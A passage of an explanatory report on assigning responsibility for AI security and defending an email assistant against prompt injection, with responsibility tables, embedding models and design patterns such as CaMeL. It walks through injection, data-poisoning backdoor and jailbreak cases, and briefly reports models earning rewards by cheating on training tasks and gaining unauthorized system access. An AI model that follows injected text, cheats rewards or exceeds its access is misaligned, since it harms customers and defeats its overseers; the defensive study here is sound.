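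The main danger is that the new team becomes a third place to send the flaw. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, warns that groups inserted between the established lines can dilute or fragment responsibility. A company that creates an AI security team should write down which controls the team builds and which it only checks. Otherwise the developers may assume the team is looking after every control.

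### One owner for each control and one for the whole risk

Each arrangement gives somebody a duty without the means to carry it out. A better rule is to assign each control to the team that can change it and make one person accountable for the whole risk. That person must notice when the controls together are not enough and be able to do something about it, but doesn't have to build anything.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, supports both parts of the rule. It proposes that organizations make a person responsible for an AI system's actions, and that the staff who manage such systems have enough authority and budget. A company could satisfy the first proposal by writing any name in a register, but the person named needs authority and budget to act on that responsibility.

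The rule is hard to apply to poisoning because the attack enters with the data and causes harm only in production. Gupta and Dasgupta left poisoning out because they considered only attacks on deployed systems. Suppose the shop trains its fraud classifier on past orders and labels an order honest if nobody disputes the payment within two months. A criminal places hundreds of small, genuine orders with the same odd phrase in the gift message. At the next retraining, the classifier learns to associate the phrase with honest customers. The criminal then uses the phrase in orders for expensive goods, paid for with stolen cards, and the classifier lets them through.

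The shop's data engineers could have limited how many training examples came from new accounts. The ML team could have tested whether unusual phrases had too much influence on the new model. The payments staff could have held back every large order from a new account, regardless of the classifier's output. Under the rule, each team owns the control it can change, and the head of payments is accountable for fraud losses.

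But the payments staff see the disputed payments weeks later and have no reason to suspect the training data. The data engineers could remove the cause but don't see the disputes. The rule gives each control an owner without making sure that the owner learns of a failure.

Huang and Huang's procedure for a misbehaving model would probably leave this gap open. The deployment team restores the previous version, consults IT support and informs business stakeholders, but the procedure does not include the ML team or the people who collect the data. Restoring the old model would stop the thefts for a while, but the criminal's orders would remain in the training data, and the next retraining could reintroduce the backdoor. That may happen soon, since financial, spam and malware models are retrained at intervals ranging from hours to months, according to AI Village.

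Whoever has the duty to respond must therefore trace a failure to its source and tell the team that owns the control there. Tracing a failure in a trained model requires a record of which data went into each version. The person who answers for the whole risk also needs authority over every team involved. A head of payments who can't make the data engineers remove the criminal's orders is too junior for that role.

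### A responsibility table for the email assistant

The shop can apply the rule to its assistant by making a register with one row for each control. A real register would list people's names instead of the job titles used here.

| Control | Accepts the remaining risk | Builds and maintains it | Checks it | Responds when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Head of customer service, for hidden text the model still follows | ML team | Security team | ML team, by restoring earlier settings and alerting the supplier |
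| Input filter | Head of customer service, for missed attacks and blocked honest emails | Application developers | Security team | Application developers, by updating the filter |
| Order-lookup permissions | Head of customer service, for any data a sender can still reach wrongly | Application developers | Security team | Security team, by suspending lookups |
| Sending replies | Head of customer service, for harmful replies that still go out | Application developers | Security team | Customer-service shift manager, by switching to manual sending |
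| Monitoring | Head of customer service, for leaks that staff notice late | Security team | ML team, by staging harmless leaks | Security team, by searching the logs for missed leaks |

The head of customer service appears in every row because they control the assistant's budget and can have staff answer the email instead. The security team should supply the attack success rates, and the ML team should report how often the filter blocks honest customers. A manager who sees only one of these figures could easily accept too much risk or spend too much avoiding it.

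The shop's ML team can't retrain the supplier's model, so in the first row it is responsible for the standing instructions, the settings and the choice of model version. If none of these makes the attack rare enough, the team fulfils its duty by reporting that. The developers can restrict order lookups without the supplier's help, so the table lists that control separately from the model's behaviour.

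The security team checks most of the controls but should not check its own monitoring. The ML team can test that monitoring by sending a fake customer's details to a test address and seeing whether anyone notices. A shop with only one technical employee can't split the duties this way and would have to pay an outsider to do some of the checking.

### Which arrangements companies have tried

Several parts of this approach are in use, mostly in separate places. Google sends jailbreak reports to the staff who train its models, and Gmail's spam team maintains its own defences. Large banks separate ownership of a risk from its oversight. These examples show that companies can run such arrangements, but not that the same division would work for a language model that reads email.

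The tables that cover all of AI security are still proposals. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in May, considers adding roles to the draft profile by Megas and colleagues. NIST prefers a list of developers, deployers, governance staff and end users. It suggests that organizations could match these roles to every outcome in its cybersecurity framework to show auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". They could then build a RACI matrix from the result.

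NIST also cautions that job titles vary so much between organizations that assigning a role to every outcome may add needless complexity and make flexible guidance look rigid. The proposed roles would not settle the shop's dispute anyway, because software developers appear among the deployers and "developers" appear among those who build models. The shop's ML team selects and tests a model that another company trained, so the team could claim to be in either group.

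The essay asks participants how organizations currently divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users, and whether the roles are new or just existing jobs that require more knowledge of AI. NIST evidently considered both questions unsettled. According to its project page, renamed NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* after the term "super intelligence", the institute is still reviewing comments on the draft. A manager can use these documents as a checklist of tasks, but should not assume that an arrangement works because it appears in one.

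### When a team refuses a control

A team is sometimes right to refuse. For example, the table would be wrong if it gave the order-lookup permissions to the ML team and that team had no access to the code. A team that refuses should therefore have to state what it lacks and who has it. The European code lists staff, money, information and computing power among the resources that responsible people need. If a team refuses because it lacks one of these, it is asking for resources, and the request should go to whoever controls the budget.

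The remaining disputes need a deadline, which is easier to set if the teams have agreed on what counts as a failure. AI Village recommends that a vendor and its customers agree on how well a model must perform, how to measure its performance and how quickly the vendor must act when the model falls short. According to its post, anti-virus companies already do something similar. They give guarantees about false alarms and missed malware, outside organizations test their products, and they promise response times for critical problems.

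Two teams in the same company could make such an agreement. The shop might require that hidden-text attacks succeed in no more than 1% of the security team's tests, and give the ML team ten working days to act if the rate is higher. This would suit the model's behaviour, which the team can only improve gradually. For the order-lookup permissions, the agreement should instead set a deadline for finishing the access check, because even one leak is unacceptable.

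Deadlines are also useful when nobody can see a solution. AI Village recounts that Codex, a code-suggestion model, reproduced memory flaws from old C programs. The engineers saw no practical way to remove or repair so much training data, and the maintainers ignored security researchers for months. This is one writer's account, but it is easy to understand why a team with no fix to offer would behave this way. A deadline would have required somebody to choose between mitigating the problem, withdrawing the feature and openly accepting the risk.

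If the deadline passes, the dispute should move to someone with authority over both teams. At the shop, the analyst and the engineer might have two working days to agree. If they did not, the head of customer service would assign the control, and the managing director would settle any remaining objection within three more days. Until the dispute is settled, the head of customer service would be responsible for the control, which gives someone with authority a reason to end the dispute. The UK Government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* similarly calls for clearly defined roles, including ownership of cyber security at a senior level.

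Containing a Critical flaw can't wait for this process. The security team should be able to suspend order lookups on the day it confirms the leak, even if the teams are still arguing about the repair. Musser and colleagues advise organizations to plan how they will choose between taking a vulnerable system offline and leaving it running with mitigations. They warn that removing a model from a complex system can have hard-to-predict effects. The shop should therefore practise answering its email without the assistant before it has to.

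The person who answers for the risk may reasonably decide to leave a flaw in place. Huang and Huang have the security team handle such exceptions, with the CISO accountable and management informed. They ask for a written record of the circumstances and for compensating controls, which reduce the risk in some other way. Their procedure includes monitoring but sets no expiry date. It also makes the CISO answer for a risk that another department may be taking for its own benefit. The product owner should sign the acceptance after the security team confirms that it describes the risk accurately.

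An acceptance should state the risk for the whole period it covers. Suppose the ML team has reduced the attack success rate to 1 per cent, and attackers send five emails a week. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model follows at least one of them is about 48 per cent over 13 weeks (1 − 0.99⁶⁵) and about 93 per cent over a year. The head of customer service might accept this once the developers have limited lookups to the sender's own orders, because an injected instruction could then do much less harm. They would have no good reason to accept it while the assistant can still fetch anyone's order, since the developers know how to prevent that.

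The shop could let the acceptance run for 90 days. It should end sooner if the supplier changes the model, the developers give the assistant a new tool, or monitoring reveals a successful attack, because any of these could make the estimate wrong. Renewal should require a new test and a new signature. If nobody has signed by the expiry date, staff approve each reply before the assistant sends it, until somebody signs.

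## Putting security expertise in machine-learning teams

The person responsible for a defence may not have the skills to build it. In the shop's responsibility table, the ML team controls the assistant's behaviour and the security team checks it. But the ML engineers may never have planned for an attacker, and the security analysts may never have evaluated a model. One remedy is embedding, in which someone with security knowledge joins the ML team and takes part in its ordinary work.

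### Why a written procedure is not enough

Software developers have rarely followed written security procedures, although sending one to an ML team would take less effort than adding security expertise to the team. Until about 2010, software companies mostly tried to improve security with long sets of instructions called secure development lifecycles. In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues cite a survey of 40 developers in which only two used such a process. Another survey found that even among 46 developers who specialized in secure software, only 30 per cent did.

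People seem to learn security more readily from each other. Weir and colleagues also cite an experiment in which student programmers learned more from a short code review with an expert than from an automated tool. In a survey of about 50 developers, the most important reason for adopting a security tool was seeing colleagues use it.

The ML practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed likewise relied on coworkers to recommend papers and explain difficult ones. Only one of the 21 had coworkers who specialized in the security of models. Many of their companies held lunchtime talks or programming contests to spread knowledge between teams, but no participant recalled one that covered attacks on models or involved the security team.

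Embedding security experts in teams may also help with disputes over who is responsible for security. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), a study of teams that combine development, security and operations, suggests mixed teams for companies where developers refuse responsibility for security and nobody is sure who has it. This advice is informed opinion from practitioners' webinars, not a measured result.

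However, embedding can be disruptive. Assal and Chiasson (2018), in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, found that some teams could follow best practice only by restructuring and reassigning tasks, which people typically considered unreasonable. A company will therefore find it easier to start with a form of embedding that leaves most jobs unchanged.

### Four forms of embedding

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to issue refunds as well as answer questions. Developing this feature involves four security tasks. Threat modelling means working out, before anyone builds the feature, what an attacker might want and how they could get it, for example by hiding a refund request in an email. Data review means checking where the emails used to adapt or test the model came from, and whether they contain private details. Before release, somebody has to run adversarial tests, which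 are deliberate attacks on the new version. If an attack succeeds after release, somebody has to respond to the incident.

Who does this work depends on the form of embedding.

| Form | Threat modelling | Data review | Adversarial tests | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security champion in the ML team | Raises likely attacks at planning meetings | Asks where new data came from | Runs a standard set of attacks | Explains the model to the security team |
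| Full-time security engineer in the ML team | Works through every significant change | Designs checks for planted or private data | Writes new attacks for each feature | Leads the ML team's part |
| ML security specialist shared by several teams | Reviews the riskiest designs | Advises on data from outsiders | Tests major releases | Investigates attacks that puzzle the others |
| Security-team member trained in ML | Examines what the model can access | Looks for sensitive records | Runs standard attacks with an ML engineer | Leads the response and calls in the ML team |

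A security champion is a team member who promotes security alongside their ordinary job. *Security champions* (2025), a standard from the UK Health Security Agency, recommends that champions take part in threat modelling, design reviews and incident response. It also requires their organization to give them time and training. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells such training, gives the example of a champion who spends 3.5 hours a week, or 10 per cent of working time, on building skills. That is a small commitment for each team, but at Secure Code Warrior's customer Sage, which has over 200 champions, it would add up to 700 hours a week, the working time of 20 people. Champions suit almost any organization that has somebody willing to do the job and a security team to support them.

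Giving each team a full-time security engineer costs a salary per team. The expense is easiest to justify at a large company with a model that attackers target constantly, such as a payment firm's fraud classifier. The engineer learns one system well and can repeat the security tests whenever it changes. A shop with one AI assistant probably wouldn't have enough work for a full-time engineer.

Several teams can share the cost of an ML security specialist, but the specialist's time soon runs short. If each team releases once a month and each release takes three days to review, one specialist can serve at most six teams, and fewer during an incident. This arrangement suits a medium-sized or large company with several ML products. The specialist should concentrate on systems that read text from outsiders or handle valuable data.

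Training an existing security analyst in ML takes some courses and part of the analyst's time. It suits a small organization with one security team and one or two models. The analyst already knows how to restrict access and investigate a break-in, and after training should also understand why one failed attempt to reproduce an attack proves little. The ML team still has to make any changes to how a model learns, because the analyst probably won't be able to.

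### What Mink and colleagues recommend

Mink and colleagues recommend combining these forms, starting with champions. A company can recruit champions or develop them from its existing staff by offering chances to learn and rewarding volunteers. It can then assign them to particular projects or to the groups that review projects.

A champion may lack the expertise or resources to build an effective defence, so Mink and colleagues also recommend a dedicated ML security role. If a company can't afford one, they suggest having somebody on the security team who understands ML better than the rest. That person could at least arrange simple defences, such as removing sensitive records from training data.

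They also want companies to set aside time for vulnerability checks during development and to assign each check explicitly, because people otherwise put their assigned work first. This would have helped the participants who said they simply followed the company's rules.

They say champions have been effective in ordinary software development, where they make colleagues more aware of security and encourage them to talk to the security team. To support this, they cite a 2018 study of how application-security experts see development and a 2021 study of privacy champions' motives, strategies and challenges. Experts and champions can describe well how the role works, but their accounts are weaker evidence that it reduces the number of vulnerabilities.

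The findings may also not fully transfer to ML teams. Mink and colleagues note that many software developers in the 2018 study already knew of common vulnerabilities and how to deal with them. Most participants in Mink and colleagues' own study failed to understand at least one basic idea about attacks on models, so a champion in an ML team may start with less knowledge. In 2023, the researchers knew of no commercial certificate in the subject.

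### What happened when outsiders tried to help

Weir and colleagues tested whether teams could improve security without a resident expert. They first interviewed 15 security professionals from 14 organizations about what had worked with developers. The answers suggested that motivating developers was one of the main ways to improve security. They then designed six hours of workshops, spread over three months, which the lead author delivered at three software organizations.

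The researchers interviewed members of the teams before the workshops, immediately afterwards and a year later. They concluded that the workshops could improve security even in teams with little or no security experience, and that the improvement lasted. For a team of ten, six hours each comes to 60 working hours plus the facilitator's time, which is a small fraction of the cost of a full-time engineer.

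The study had no comparison group because the researchers considered a parallel team impractical. They used each team's starting point and its leaders' existing plans to estimate what would have happened without the workshops. The results also come from interviews, and people who attended a workshop may describe their work more favourably without writing safer code. The study is reasonable evidence that a whole team can take on security duties, but it didn't test attacks on models.

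Weir and colleagues also describe two less successful attempts. In one, by Türpe and colleagues, 37 members of a large project had a single penetration test (an authorized attack on their system) followed by a workshop. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions.

In the other, Poller and colleagues followed a team of about 15 developers after consultants had challenged and taught them about security flaws in their product. The consultants were not there to advise on how the team organized its work. The developers were under pressure to add features, and their usual planning process did not accommodate goals like "improve security". Poller and colleagues concluded that security works best as a team effort and that developers need to see its business value.

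A company that embeds a security specialist in an ML team should therefore let that person change how the team plans its work. At the shop, the specialist would probably replace "make refunds safe" on the team's task list with "show that hidden text cannot trigger a refund to another account", which a developer can schedule and finish.

### Objections and replies

One objection to putting security experts in these teams is that they are expensive. A participant in the study by Mink and colleagues put the cost at millions of dollars a year, for "three or four very expensive individuals". The participant was a defence contractor who regularly saw attacks on models. The estimate is believable for that kind of work but is little help in working out the cost of protecting an email assistant.

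Even a company with the money to hire security experts may struggle to find them. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) and found that a shortage of skilled staff made the other difficulties worse. In a case study in OWASP's *Security Champions*, a company with more than 15 development teams could not put a security specialist in each, so it appointed security champions. The first challenge was still persuading managers to provide the time and money.

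Much of the work doesn't need rare skills. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses. The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal numbers, and sometimes better. A champion could learn to run one of the team's tests, in which a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image.

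Other attacks do require a specialist. In one operation, the red team first used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used injected text to make the model write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract private data. A champion with half a day a week is unlikely to develop such an attack. A small company could hire a specialist for a few days before a major launch and leave the routine tests to its champion.

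The rest of the team may also leave security to the expert, a danger that Mink and colleagues raise, citing earlier research on software teams. The shop's ML engineers might rewrite the assistant's instructions without thinking about attackers because they assume the expert will check the changes. The team would then learn little about security, and its defences would depend on one person who may leave.

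Sharing duties can reduce this risk. The engineer who proposes a change should write the first draft of the threat model, and the expert should correct it. When a test finds a flaw, somebody other than the expert should normally fix it. The names in the responsibility table should stay the same when the expert joins, because the expert helps the owners of the controls and doesn't replace them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar division of work for a related problem. The company trains its models partly on practice tasks, some of which let a model earn a reward by cheating. In April 2026 it stopped changes to these tasks for about a month. The people who had built the tasks tested and repaired them, while dedicated teams rebuilt the underlying software. The company flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks and put them back into use only after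 repair. Some reviewers still wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks remained in training for longer than they should have.

An embedded engineer may also start to put the team's deadlines ahead of its security. Someone who works with the same colleagues every day and whose pay depends on the same launch will find it hard to argue for a delay. Champions face even more of this pressure because they have another job to do. Slides hosted by the security company cryptovision (2025) list conflicting responsibilities, lack of time and missing management support among the obstacles researchers have identified for champions.

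A full-time engineer should therefore work with the ML team every day but report to the head of security, who sets their goals and assesses their performance. If the engineer considers the refund feature unsafe and the ML manager disagrees, the head of customer service, who is already accountable for the assistant's remaining risk, should decide. A champion usually reports to the ML manager, so they need protected hours and a contact in the security team who can raise objections on their behalf.

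This arrangement also has a drawback: ML engineers may see the security engineer as an inspector and stop discussing ideas at an early stage, when advice is most useful. The research described above didn't compare reporting lines, so the choice rests on judgement. Large banks separate the people who oversee a risk from the unit that takes it, also to keep oversight independent. We think independence matters more when the security engineer can block a release, and that a champion who only gives advice doesn't need it.

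### What Microsoft and Anthropic report

Microsoft's AI red team is closest to a shared specialist, though it is a team rather than one person. Microsoft officially set it up in 2018, when it mainly looked for ordinary security flaws and altered inputs that fooled classifiers. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to mitigate them.

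Bullwinkel and colleagues say more about the people the red team works with than about its own staff. The team consults specialists in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity when its members can't judge how dangerous an answer is. It is also working with psychologists, sociologists and medical experts on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. An ML security specialist can't be an expert on every kind of harm, so they need to know when to ask someone else.

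The work also requires ordinary security knowledge. In one product that processed videos, the red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that might have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The team that ran the product updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Someone who knew only how to attack models would probably have missed this flaw.

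Another approach is to move staff to security work temporarily. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers switched from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

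This avoided the conflict with deadlines, because managers paused the competing work. It also gave many engineers security experience they could take back to their teams. But the knowledge may fade once features become the priority again, and a small company can't stop product development for several months.

Anthropic acknowledges that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

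Neither account shows how well these arrangements work. Microsoft's figures show how much testing the red team did, but not how many flaws it missed or whether embedded engineers would have found more. Anthropic lists improvements such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it made many changes at once and had no comparison group. It also judged for itself whether teams had met the criteria. Both companies have far more money and specialist staff than most, so their experience is weak evidence of what a smaller company could achieve.

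In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Embedding security expertise in machine-learning teams could also verge on theater if a company points to its security champions but can't name anything they have changed.

### Signs that embedding works or has failed

A company can start by measuring the share of releases that someone tested by attacking them before they went live. For a learned component, releases should include new model versions from the supplier, changes to the standing instructions and new tools, because any of these can create a flaw. A company that tested 9 of 12 such changes in a quarter would have a share of 75 per cent. The security team should look at each of the three untested releases, because one that gave the assistant a new power matters more than two that corrected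 its greeting. It should also check which attacks the tests used, because a team can reach 100 per cent by running the same easy attack every time.

Another useful measure is how long it takes after a report arrives for a named person to accept responsibility for the flaw. Putting a ticket in a team's queue shouldn't count as acceptance, because the team can still refuse it. The shop's teams have two working days to agree on an owner, so regularly taking longer would be a bad sign. The company should track the longest delay as well as the typical one, since a short average can hide a single report that two teams passed back and forth for months.

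Checking whether the embedded person is active also helps. UKHSA rates a team green if it has a named, trained and active champion, amber if the champion is named but not active, and red if there is no champion. It also expects champions to attend security meetings at least monthly. These checks take little effort, but a champion can attend every meeting without affecting a release.

The number of flaws found is harder to interpret. It may rise after an expert arrives because the tests have improved, and fall later because the system is safer or because people have stopped looking. The company can learn more by tracking who repairs the flaws. If the expert still makes most of the repairs after a year, the other developers have probably handed over their share of the work. An expert who hasn't changed or delayed any release in that time may be putting the team's deadlines ahead of security.

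The shop may receive too few real reports for any of these figures to be useful. It could instead send the ML team a realistic test report of a leak while the champion is on holiday, and time how long it takes somebody to accept it. If nobody accepts the report until the champion returns, the shop has appointed an expert but the ML team has not learned to deal with security itself.

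## Building defences across the whole system

Even with a security expert on it, the shop's ML team controls only part of what could stop the leak. The leak happens only if the hidden text reaches the model, the model follows it, the software fetches somebody else's order, and a reply carries that order to the attacker. A change at any of these points can prevent the leak, and only the second is inside the model.

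Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it is extremely hard to build a model that withstands every prompt injection. They note that researchers have not solved the older problem of images doctored to fool models after more than a decade. But they believe a system can stay secure even if its model is vulnerable, provided its developers plan for successful attacks on the model.

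Building defences across the whole system requires distinguishing between two kinds of defence. Some, such as a check on an order page of who is logged in, provide a guarantee that holds for every input as long as the code behind it is correct. Others, such as extra training, better instructions and AI-based filters, are heuristic. They make an attack less likely to succeed but always let some inputs through.

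### What a filter adds to a vulnerable model

The shop's quickest option is a filter that checks each outgoing reply and blocks any that seem to leak an order. Suppose the filter misses 20 per cent of the leaking replies in a test collection. The model follows the hidden text in 6 per cent of attempts, so if the two failures are independent, 1.2 per cent of attacks get through (0.06 × 0.20).

The two defences are independent if emails that fool the model are no more likely than others to produce replies that fool the filter. An attacker can try to break this independence. The hidden text could tell the model to translate the order into another language or put a full stop between the letters of the address. If the filter misses every reply disguised this way, the same emails defeat both defences, and up to 6 per cent of attacks succeed. The shop measured the 20 per cent rate on undisguised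 replies, so it doesn't know the rate for disguised ones.

Even 1.2 per cent is a poor result for a flaw that exposes customers' orders. Fifty independent emails would have about a 45 per cent chance of causing at least one leak, compared with 95 per cent without the filter. A second filter with the same miss rate would reduce the 1.2 per cent to 0.24 per cent if the two filters' errors were independent. But if both use similar language models, they will probably miss many of the same replies, and the shop will have paid for a second filter that adds little protection.

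### Data and training

The useful way to control data is to choose what to include and record where it came from. If the ML team removes every customer's address from the emails it uses to adapt a model, the model can't learn those addresses from those emails. Limiting how many examples any one source can contribute makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out. The shop's data engineers can take both measures for the fraud classifier, but only the supplier can take them for most of the data used to train the email assistant.

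Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class adversarial training as a heuristic defence, but it may be the only defence against misbehaviour that no access rule covers, such as an insulting reply. The shop has to ask its supplier to do this training for the email assistant.

### The model and the text it reads

The shop's ML team could use the standing instructions to tell the model to treat everything in a customer's email as information and never as a command. This change takes an afternoon and might reduce the 6 per cent considerably, but it guarantees nothing.

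The application developers control what reaches the model. They can use ordinary code to remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background. This stops one way of hiding an instruction, but the attacker can still write the instruction in black, since nobody at the shop reads the email before the assistant answers it.

A filter on incoming email has weaknesses too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture retailer whose chatbot uses a classifier to refuse questions that aren't about furniture. The classifier classifies each message as a whole, so an attacker can get an unrelated request past it by including a real question about a sofa. A stricter version accepts only messages that resemble a request on an approved list, but it also blocks honest customers whose requests the developers didn't anticipate.

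Developers should also ask who can write to each source the model reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk low when a chatbot looks up answers in the company's own documents, because the company can presumably identify an employee who planted an attack. They assume the documents don't include product reviews, which outsiders can write.

Removing text from the model's input once it has served its purpose can also help. In another of their examples, a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message so that the model doesn't see the instruction when it writes its answer. The instruction can still affect the search.

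### Restricting the order lookup

The shop's best control is over the tools the model may use. The developers can change the order lookup so that ordinary code identifies the email's sender, finds the account for that address, and lets the assistant read only that account's orders while it handles the email. The lookup function would then no longer accept a customer's name or account number from the model.

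If hidden text makes the model request another customer's order, the lookup returns nothing. Whatever the model does, the order can now leak this way only if the lookup code has a bug. The model may still follow hidden text in 6 per cent of attempts, but an attacker who succeeds gets only their own orders. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend either the same limit or asking customers to log in when the model tries to act on an order.

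The code has to verify who sent an email, because anyone can forge the sender's name and address. It can check the digital signature that many mail providers add to outgoing messages, and send the reply only to the address registered for the account. The same limit has to cover anything else that carries data between customers, such as a memory of past conversations.

Hidden text can still make the assistant give a wrong delivery date, promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, or write something that embarrasses the shop when the customer posts a screenshot. An honest customer might also forward an email without noticing an instruction in it, and the assistant might then follow that instruction and take an action on the customer's order. This would become more serious if the developers later let the assistant cancel orders.

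The restriction also makes the assistant less useful to the shop. The assistant can no longer help a customer who writes from a work address, or someone asking when a gift will arrive. If 70 of 1,000 emails a day are of this kind and each takes an employee four minutes, the restriction adds almost five hours of work a day. The head of customer service can compare that figure with the harm. The shop could reduce the extra work by replying with a link that asks the customer to log in.

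### Designs for assistants with more tools

Limiting access to one account works because each email to the shop concerns one customer. A personal assistant that manages someone's inbox and calendar needs to read nearly everything that person can read, so a similar limit would make it useless.

For such assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle. Once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to design a system around this principle and use them in ten example applications.

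| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get a wrong action from the list by writing to the model directly |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
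| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program handles the outside text | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's message after using it | Influence the step before the deletion |

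Suppose a user asks an assistant to email their boss today's schedule. With a fixed plan, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add another action or change the recipient, but it can alter the message the boss receives.

A fixed plan gives little protection if the permitted tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that can only search for and move files. Injected text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

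Asking the user to confirm each action can prevent many attacks, and it seems simpler than redesigning the system. But tired or busy people approve actions without reading them, and someone using a smartwatch may struggle to review an email. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen.

### How CaMeL limits the damage

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on the two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that Willison's design protects the plan from injected text but doesn't protect the data that the plan handles. CaMeL adds a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

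Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting minutes to the address in Bob's last email. The planning model receives only this request, never Bob's email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the email, has a quarantined model with no tools extract the address, and sends the minutes there. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

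Now suppose an attacker has planted text in the email that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. With only the two models, the assistant would send the minutes to the attacker. In CaMeL, the interpreter tags every value. The address's tag traces it to an email, and the minutes' tag lists their permitted readers. Before calling the email tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy and blocks the call because the attacker isn't a permitted reader.

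According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants with tools, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. This is a much stronger result than heuristic defences offer, because CaMeL relies on code rather than on the model recognizing an attack. But a benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and tools, whereas a company has to write security policies for its own tools. A policy that lists too many permitted readers will let data out.

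This design also makes assistants less useful, because the planning model has to decide what to do before the system reads the outside text, which is difficult when the next step depends on what the text contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of assistants that pass work to each other, predicts that this problem will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is reasonable, but better planning won't help with a request such as "do whatever the attached instructions require", because the user is asking the assistant to take its instructions from the document.

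CaMeL enforces its policies when the program calls a tool, by which time the assistant may have completed half the task. The later *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state which events must or must not follow each other, so that software can check a plan before running it.

CaMeL would need changes to work for the shop's assistant, because it relies on a trusted user to make the request. The assistant's requests come from customers' emails, which are untrusted, so a planning model that read them would be open to attack from the start.

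The shop's developers can avoid this by writing the plan themselves. Their code would identify the sender, fetch that account's orders, have a model without tools draft an answer, and send the answer to the registered address. The model would never choose an action, but staff would have to answer any email with a request the developers hadn't planned for.

### Outputs and monitoring

Even if the lookup and the reply address are restricted, an attacker could steal a customer's order details by forging an email from that customer and using the image trick that Thacker describes. The shop would send its reply to the real customer, whose mail program might then pass the details to the attacker. The application developers can prevent this by sending replies as plain text and having ordinary code remove all web addresses except the shop's own.

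That control gives a guarantee about images and links, but it doesn't make the rest of the text accurate or polite. For that, the shop needs a heuristic filter or a person to check the replies. Having staff read every reply would remove most of the benefit of an assistant, so the shop could require their approval only for replies that promise money.

Monitoring usually can't prevent the first leak, because the assistant replies within seconds. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes when it detects worrying behaviour in its most capable models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An attacker who sent the shop's original assistant one email a minute would have about an 84 per cent chance of at least one leak in those 30 minutes. The alert would still limit how many customers the attacker reached.

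In OpenAI's system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The shop can't inspect a supplier's model this way, but its security team can log every email, lookup and reply.

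The restriction on lookups makes this log more useful. A request for a stranger's order used to look like any other, but now the code refuses it and can raise an alarm immediately. The security team can be fairly sure that the alarm means an attack, a model error or a bug. A guarantee at one stage can therefore provide a reliable signal for a heuristic defence at another.

### When the model's judgement is the product

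Outer controls are much less useful for a spam filter. The shop could protect its orders because ordinary code can check who owns an order without relying on the model, but ordinary code can't check which emails are spam in the same way, since a program that could do so would itself be the spam filter. If an attacker finds wording that the model accepts, the product has failed even if every access rule around it works.

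Spam filters were early targets of research on evasion attacks, and Bieringer and colleagues observe that all classifiers are vulnerable to them in principle. They describe attackers and defenders as being in an arms race. The ML team therefore has to make the model itself more robust by training it on new attacks, testing it against adversaries and retraining it often. The same applies to a malware detector or to Thacker's reader of security logs.

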